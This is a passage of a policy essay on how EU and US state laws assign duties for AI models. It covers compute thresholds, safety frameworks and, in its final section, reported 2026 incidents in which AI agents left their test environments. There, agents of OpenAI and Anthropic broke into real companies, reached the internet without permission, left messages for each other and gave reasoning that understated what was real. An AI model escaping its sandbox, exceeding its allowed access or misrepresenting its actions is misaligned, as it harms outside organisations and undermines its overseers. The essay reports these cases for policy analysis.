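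Under Article 25, the city would become the provider if it put its own name on the tool, substantially modified it, or gave a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk, such as an ordinary chatbot.

The original provider has some influence over this through its documentation. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft guidance under which a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. A chatbot company can avoid this by ruling out recruitment in its terms. If the city ranks applicants with the chatbot anyway, the city takes on a provider's duties for a product whose inner workings it has never seen. This is fair if the city ignored a clear warning, but less fair if the company ruled out recruitment in its terms and then marketed the chatbot to personnel departments. Regulators should therefore look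 at how companies sell these products as well as at their documentation.

### What each party cannot see

Even if everyone complies, the developer does not see the city's applicants, and the city does not know how training shaped the model. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, argue that the Act's separation of provider from deployer creates "structurally imposed black boxes". A tool that passes a fairness test on its own may still contribute to unfair hiring, because the outcome also depends on how staff use its scores.

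Their remedy is to examine both sides together. As outside assessors of a recruitment tool in a large public-sector organisation, they mapped the supplier's software and the employer's hiring process as a single network, in which each step's result feeds the next. An eligibility check, for example, applies fixed criteria to an application and passes the result to a later decision. An assessor can then trace an error from the software to the choice of whom to interview. Because the paper evaluates the method and not the hiring, it shows that an outsider can study both sides at once, but not how often the split between them conceals a harm.

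AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make the problem worse. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver goods in person. A later version did much better at Anthropic, but when the same system ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

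The losses were trivial, but the developer had tested the system on the same task in its own offices and still did not learn how it would behave in someone else's. The paper argues that the Act assumes risks are stable and roles are clearly separate, that agents undermine both assumptions, and that making providers disclose more does not solve the problem of responsibility being spread over many parties.

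Teichmann defends the division on the grounds of control and foreseeability. A developer can foresee general dangers such as malware, but it cannot ensure that an official reads an application before rejecting it. The deployer can, and the information passed from developer to deployer is supposed to connect the two.

This is a good reason to divide the duties, but it does not show that documents are enough to connect them. EU legislators seem to have had some doubts about that too. In July 2026 they amended Article 25 of the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the digital omnibus on AI. When a new provider takes over a system, the amended article requires the original provider to disclose known limitations and failure modes and to give access for testing. An existing duty to agree in writing on information and technical help now expressly covers companies that supply AI models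 for high-risk systems. Companies that breach either duty can be fined.

Access for testing is more useful than another document because the recruitment firm could try the model on realistic job applications. The rules have two weaknesses. The original provider does not have to cooperate if it has clearly said that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The requirement for a written agreement also covers open-weight general-purpose models, although it is hard to see how a developer could sign an agreement with every firm that downloads its weights.

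### When a modified model gets a new provider

Article 25 deals with systems. For models, the Act has no test of how much someone must change before becoming responsible for the result, so the Commission devised one. The European Commission considers a downstream modifier to be the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, it asks whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. For the model in this example, the line is

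$$\frac{6 \times 10^{25}}{3} = 2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}.$$

If a pharmaceutical company trains the model further with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, it does not become a provider, and the duties stay with the first developer. If it uses 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, it becomes the provider of a new model. Its general documentation only has to cover the modification and the new data. But the Commission presumes that the new model, like the original, has systemic risk, so the company must notify the Commission and take on the safety and security duties itself.

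The Commission made the threshold relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, so an absolute figure would have treated modifiers of small and large models differently for the same change. The Commission also reasoned that the first developer cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should allow for them in its own assessment.

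The EU's threshold is lower than SB 1047's fixed 3 × 10^25 FLOP if the original model was trained with less than 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and higher if it was trained with more. Someone modifying a 3 × 10^26 FLOP model could use almost 10^26 FLOP, enough to train a frontier model of a few years ago, without reaching the EU's threshold for becoming a provider. The Commission treats the threshold as an indication, so it could still decide that such a modification was significant.

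If modifiers neither know nor can estimate how much compute went into the original model, the Commission substitutes one third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, where the threshold is 10^25, and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models, where it is 10^23.

The fallback reverses the result of the first example. A company that adds 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP becomes a provider only if it does not know the original model's training compute. A developer could therefore leave its customers with heavy duties by keeping that figure secret. The Commission could easily prevent this, because developers already calculate the figure for their notification and could include it in the information they owe to firms that build on the model.

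Few modifications today come close to the compute threshold, as the Commission acknowledges. Teichmann considers it unsettled when a modifier becomes a provider, and suggests looking at how far the model's behaviour has changed or whether someone has adapted it for a high-risk use. Those tests would track the risk more closely than compute does. But a compute threshold lets a company work out before it starts whether it will become a provider, which may matter more to a start-up than precision.

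### Cheap changes to open-weight models

Compute is a poor guide to how much harm a modification can do, because removing an open model's safeguards takes very little compute. Reversing Qwen 2's answers on Xinjiang took 0.03 percent of training time. At the same proportion, modifying a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP would take 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the amount that makes the modifier a new provider.

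This does not make the one-third rule wrong. If everyone who removed a safeguard became a provider, the duty to assess systemic risk would fall on hobbyists who could not carry it out and criminals who would ignore it. The rule leaves the responsibility with the first developer, which has the money and expertise to study such changes and knows before release that people will make them. The Code (Samwald et al.) makes that responsibility more concrete by requiring safeguards that are robust enough for the way a company releases its model, including against fine-tuning meant to defeat them.

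It is unclear whether any safeguard can survive once a model's weights are public. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model during training could work. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed text related to biological threats, using a keyword filter and then an AI classifier. They trained another on unfiltered data for comparison. The filtering accounted for less than 1 percent of the training compute.

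The filtered models knew far less about biological threats than the others and did as well on unrelated tasks. They were also substantially resistant when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about such threats. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps, and filtering outperformed them by more than a factor of ten.

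Those 300 million tokens are about 0.05 percent of the original 550 billion. Crossing the one-third line would take roughly 600 times as many. The study therefore covers the kind of modification for which the first developer remains responsible, and it shows that the developer can do something about at least some of these modifications.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. Because filtering works by removing knowledge, it would do little against harassment or fraud, which require no rare expertise. The models were also small. By the usual rule of thumb, training each one took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the 10^23 at which the Commission generally begins to treat a model as general-purpose and less than 1/400 of the systemic-risk threshold. A frontier model might work out some of the missing biology from the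 other things it had learned.

The study also reveals a problem with the timing of the Act's duties. A developer who filters the data has to do so before pretraining, but in the guidelines the life cycle only begins with pretraining, and the full assessment under the Code comes just before release. If the developer discovers dangerous knowledge at that point, the most durable remedy would be to retrain the model from scratch. Article 55 covers risks that arise from development, and the Code mentions data filtering as one possible safeguard, but neither requires filtering.

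The notification would be a good time to raise the matter, because it may arrive before training has started. At present it has to include little more than the amount of compute and how the developer estimated it. The Commission could also ask whether the developer plans to publish the weights and, if so, what it will filter out. Answering would take the developer almost no effort.

EU legislators have dealt with one harm from modified models differently. From December 2, 2026, the digital omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the adopted text, a provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to generate such material, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification". A deployer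 that gets around the safeguards to make such images also breaks the ban.

Here responsibility depends on what the provider could foresee and what the deployer meant to do, not on a FLOP count. This works better for the open-weight image generator that Bengio complained about. A similar rule for biological weapons would be harder to write, because abusive images are easy to recognise but a dangerous paragraph about a virus can be hard to tell from a textbook passage.

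### Enforcement, and what the digital omnibus changed

These duties applied for a year before anyone could penalise developers for breaching them. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, require safeguards or a recall, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $10 million in the earlier example of a first violation under SB 1047. The fines do not compensate victims, who have to rely on other laws, including the revised Product Liability Directive.

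Developers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission will not make them retrain those models if doing so is impossible or disproportionately burdensome. This is reasonable, though it means regulators will wait longest to scrutinize the models they know least about.

The digital omnibus did not amend Articles 51 to 55, so the compute threshold, the notification requirement and the developer's safety duties are unchanged. It removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal act and give it general validity throughout the EU. The Code's safety chapter therefore remains voluntary, and the Commission can only assess whether the Code is adequate and publish its assessment.

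The omnibus also made the AI Office responsible, with some exceptions, for systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group. For these systems, officials can inspect premises in the EU, seal records, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. This partly closes the gap between model and system oversight, because one authority can examine both the training and the product if a developer's own chatbot causes harm.

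The largest change affects everyone in the chain except the model's developer. The European Union postponed most duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. These duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amended Article 25 is also delayed, because it belongs to the same chapter. Until then, the Commission can fine the developer of the model behind the recruitment tool, but the AI Act places few duties on the firm that sells the tool or the city that uses it. Starting with the developer makes sense for catastrophic risks, but the employer is better placed to notice biased hiring, so for that risk the employer's duties should have come first.

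## California's SB 53 and the state laws like it: holding developers to their own safety plans

On September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a narrower bill by the same senator, Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires the largest developers to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it, and the state can seek penalties if they don't. It does not prescribe how to make a model safe or forbid a developer to release a dangerous one. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that share most of SB 53's wording.

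Under these laws, developers write most of their own rules, so the protection the laws provide depends on what developers promise. Researchers have begun to grade those promises.

### Whom SB 53 covers

Like SB 1047, SB 53 uses a training-compute threshold. The full text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to a *large* frontier developer, one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

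SB 1047 used the cost of training instead of revenue. A revenue test spares small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's model is. A start-up could spend a billion dollars of investors' money on a training run and escape most of SB 53 until its revenue passed the threshold. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but SB 53's civil penalties for breaking those duties apply only to large developers.

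The law is about *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
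- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 places no duties on deployers, and a company that modifies someone else's model seems to become a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. SB 1047 would have set that threshold at 3 × 10^25.

### What a developer owes at each stage

SB 53 requires little of developers during training. A large developer's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft, but the law does not require developers to test models during training, filter the data or be able to shut down a run. SB 1047 would have required the ability to shut down a run before training began.

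The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model's abilities dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside assessors and its response to incidents. The developer must also explain how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

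The developer must publish a transparency report by the day of release, describing the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must explain the redactions.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. This is clearer than the EU's position, under which a model that only speeds up its developer's own research may fall outside the AI Act. But the duty is to summarise "any assessment", so what the state learns depends on how much the developer has committed to assess.

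Any frontier developer must report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, or punish them for reporting one. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

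In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing who qualifies for its whistleblower protections. An engineer who works on a model's coding skills and notices the model hiding its actions would probably not be covered. "Illusion" is too strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside SB 53's coverage who report a violation of it. But that law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and SB 53 makes very little dangerous conduct illegal.

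Suppose a large developer's tests show that its new model has the ability described in the earlier pathogen example. If the company's framework requires it to hold back such a model, releasing it breaks the law. If the framework requires only that senior staff weigh the risks and benefits, the company can release the model as long as they do so and the company publishes an honest summary of the tests. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release if the risk was unreasonable. The legislature acknowledges in SB 53's findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but no section of the law requires due care.

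SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005 percent of revenue, whereas the EU could fine the same company up to 3 percent. A company could commit several violations, and other laws still apply, but the fine alone will not change a decision about a major release.

### What the law took from the expert report, and what legislators removed

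Much of this design follows the advice of the working group that Newsom convened after the veto. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of its leaders. The group's June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, and that outsiders evaluate models.

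SB 53 adopted the advice on disclosure, whistleblowers and incidents. It did much less about outside evaluation. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties and report how much they were involved, but it could apparently report that it used none.

Legislators then weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made the assessments of internal use confidential. They also narrowed several kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm, so stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and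 demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

This narrowing mattered in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. Senator Wiener called the omission a mistake. SB 1047 would have covered events that raised the risk of critical harm even if they hurt no one. That definition is better, because the main reason to collect incident reports is to learn from the incidents that did not become disasters.

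OpenAI had opposed SB 53. After the hack, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The state is also investigating, the California Department of Justice announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). A developer can break SB 53 even if an incident is not reportable. If a developer's framework promised to isolate models during tests and the developer did not, it would have breached that framework even if nobody was hurt.

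### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) use SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, its definition of catastrophic risk and its ten topics for a framework. The laws differ mainly in timing and supervision.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
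|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; amendments March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Own whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
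| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments then replaced the whole text with one modelled on California's. The new version sets out specific documents and deadlines but is hardly more specific about safety. It has no rules on audits or whistleblowers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that it also lowered the fines in the original proposal.

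The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still goes further than California's in a few places. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic in its framework. It also needs the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. From January 2027, to develop or operate a frontier model in New York, it must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers little more than the company's ownership and contact details.

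The most important difference may be the regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office may be able to define "in detail", for example by asking for thresholds that an outsider could measure. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the definitions of who and what the law covers.

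Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the law's requirements, including any material failure by the developer to follow its framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

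Under California's law, the Attorney General might learn that a company has broken its safety plan only if an employee reports it or an accident reveals it. Illinois's auditors will look for breaches every year. But they will check whether the company complied with the law and its own plan, so they could truthfully approve a company that had followed a weak plan.

Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as a patchwork, which OpenAI had warned of when it opposed SB 1047. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues instead that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because their laws are so similar and the large developers operate in all of them. This seems closer to the truth for frontier models. Unless Congress overrides the laws, a company that reports incidents within 72 hours, protects whistleblowers and hires an auditor will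 meet most of the requirements in all three.

### What the companies promise

Developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks companies had published by December 2025.

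Nine of the twelve specify when or how often the company will test its models, typically during training, before release and afterwards. This commitment can be quite precise. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, calls for light tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) doubles. A run that grew from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would trigger three such tests, at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25. The developer also tests the model after each phase of post-training, and before giving it new tools or letting new teams use it.

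All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, and most tie those safeguards to capability thresholds. The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR compared has two thresholds, *High* and *Critical*. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI promises sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. It promises them for a Critical model during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

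Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also pairs each threshold with required safeguards. Its lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use them. The higher threshold is the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

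Many companies also promise on paper to stop under certain conditions, with nine frameworks covering releases and eight covering development. Meta, for example, promises to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if the company cannot mitigate the risk. These promises matter most for SB 53, because the law itself sets no conditions for stopping.

### How good the frameworks are

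*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the same twelve companies' frameworks. The researchers work at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. They gave each framework a percentage score on each of 65 weighted criteria, which they based on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51 percent, the score a company would get by copying the best existing practice on every criterion.

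| Dimension | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |

Risk identification has the lowest median score. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks they had not already listed, and focused on familiar categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. But risk analysis is arguably weaker, because a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score only 28 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" in their frameworks without explaining how to measure them.

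Vague wording makes this worse, since most companies say that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold them to account. They also note that it is still legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53.

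The low scores call for some caution, because the benchmark comes from SaferAI's own earlier work and applies standards from industries with decades of practice to a young one. The researchers also scored only the documents, so a company might do more or less than it promises. But because a company cannot violate a commitment it never made, the documents are the right thing to study for SB 53.

For the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded companies on their safety frameworks in July 2026. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The results broadly agree with SaferAI's, but they are not fully independent confirmation, because the index judges frameworks on the same four dimensions. The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, and its index gives companies credit for endorsing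 a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, though that credit falls outside the safety frameworks category.

According to the index, OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews severe risks, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement. A promise to stop is less reliable if the people under the most commercial pressure decide when it applies.

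### Principles or prescriptive rules

The case for SB 53's design is that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. Anthropic made this argument about SB 1047, after finding its own policy hard to apply, and SaferAI's results support it. If the best risk analysis in the industry scores 28 percent, legislators have no good method to copy into a statute. A test required by law in 2025 might be useless by 2027, while a company can revise its framework in a week. Publishing frameworks also lets companies learn from each other, and the gap between the median score of 18 percent and the ceiling of 51 percent suggests they have plenty to learn.

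One objection to SB 53, as to the EU's Code, is that a company can set itself a weak standard. The law gives it a reason to, because a company is easier to sue when its commitments are precise. Suppose one company promises to test its model every time effective compute doubles, and another promises to test "as appropriate". If both skip a test, only the first has clearly broken its framework.

Other pressures discourage vagueness. Vague frameworks attract bad grades and bad press, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice are asked to define measurable risk levels. A company that published a single framework for Europe and California would probably make its European promises enforceable in California too. But the companies the public most needs the law to restrain, those that don't sign the Code and don't mind bad press, can still write vague frameworks.

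A company can also loosen its framework later. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to their red lines. Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which replaced the version METR had compared. The company reasoned that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the less careful ones may set the pace of development.

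This argument is serious because a pause by one company might achieve little if its rivals were months behind and had weaker safeguards. But every developer can truthfully say the same about the others. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the industry without any company deciding to lower them.

SB 53 lets a company weaken its safety framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. This addresses a complaint in the SaferAI study that outsiders could not tell a sensible revision from a retreat. But the law does not say what counts as a good justification, and "our competitors have not stopped" would apparently be enough. If a safety promise matters only when it is hard to keep, a law that lets the company withdraw it at that point offers little protection. Lawmakers who want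 a developer to stop at some level of danger will have to put that duty in the statute, where it would also bind the developer's competitors.

Lawmakers can use prescriptive rules for some things and principles for others. The peer ceiling for governance was 75 percent, far above the 28 percent for risk analysis, and Stelling and colleagues suggest the reason is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a position similar to an executive risk officer. A law could require internal audits and a risk officer now, because neither depends on knowing how to measure a model's danger. Illinois has already done something similar by requiring outside audits.

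*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California enforces SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. New York and Illinois can penalise a developer for failing "to comply with its own frontier AI framework", the same words California uses. If a California court rules that a developer can never be in breach of a promise to act "as appropriate", developers will cite the decision in the other two states.

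## Harm before release: AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The companies were still testing these agents, so no deployer or customer was involved. The incidents therefore show what a developer alone can be responsible for. They also test a view common among SB 1047's opponents, that regulation should begin when a product reaches the public.

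Both companies were measuring how well their models could hack. Developers run such tests partly to decide what safeguards a model needs, and they leave out many of the safeguards that customers get to see what the model can do without them. The safety of everyone outside the company then depends on the test environment being sealed.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company spent May and June training several research models it did not plan to release. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents reaching the internet and leaving messages for each other, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early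 July the agents caused an outage. The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and OpenAI resumed testing.

Between July 10 and July 12, agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. One of the unreleased research models, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied private test data into a public dataset. The agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) adds that the agents entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used other people's accounts on at least four more services.

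The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without naming OpenAI as the source. OpenAI received a security alert on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told Hugging Face and the public on July 21. Hugging Face had therefore published news of the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26.

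OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company also isolated its test environments more strictly. It began requiring automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Outside evaluators later found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company has since extended that monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs of its most capable models.

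### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It began notifying the affected organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

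In one of the first three incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

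Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude generally described the real systems as part of a simulation in its written reasoning.

In a later assessment, Anthropic said that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence that the environment was real. The model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had looked for the incidents voluntarily and published them quickly, but its first explanation was still too favourable to its own model, so regulators should treat a developer's first report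 as provisional.

Anthropic has since hardened its test environments, improved its monitoring, added tests for the behaviours it found, and set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It also agreed to let METR investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

A third company, Google, disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

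### Who could have prevented the harm

A law that applied only once a model was released would not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never released it. Howard is still right that weights on a secure server harm nobody, but OpenAI had also connected this model to tools, given it tasks and left it running. Howard's proposal might have covered that, because it included systems that a company runs only for itself.

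All three usual grounds for a duty apply to OpenAI. It controlled both the model and the test environment. Some of its staff had known since late May that agents were reaching the internet, although the people who led the response in early July did not understand how serious this was. OpenAI could also have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. It already monitored models' reasoning in many training runs, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

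Another warning was that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents rarely gave up on a task, and some tried increasingly risky methods. Only the developer could notice this pattern and remove the tasks, or train the model to stop.

Anthropic's case is less clear because it shared control with Irregular, so a developer can share the blame with another company even before release. But Anthropic chose its partner, supplied models without their usual safeguards and held records of what the models had done. It could have checked the internet connection or read the records sooner. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That would also be a sensible legal rule, because the victims had no dealings with either company and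 could not have known which one made the mistake. If Irregular was at fault, Anthropic could recover its costs through their contract.

### For and against duties on internal use

These were tests, but companies also use unreleased models for work, for example on their own software. One reason to regulate both is that a model can be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. A developer that checks only the public product may therefore miss most of the risk.

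The best models are also often internal. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. If the law excluded internal general-purpose models, it could cover weaker systems while leaving out the most capable ones. Developers increasingly use these models to help build their successors, so a fault they miss could affect later models too, and outsiders have little chance of noticing it.

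However, a duty to report on research could expose secrets and slow experiments. Competitors could learn from a report that a model exists, what it can do and how the company trained it, and hackers could learn about weaknesses the company has not yet fixed. Many experiments have surprising results, and researchers would get less done if they had to explain each one to an official.

The secrecy problem is manageable because a report to a regulator does not have to be public. California already keeps its summaries of risks from internal use confidential. To protect the victims, Anthropic has not published most of its transcripts, but it has given METR access to them.

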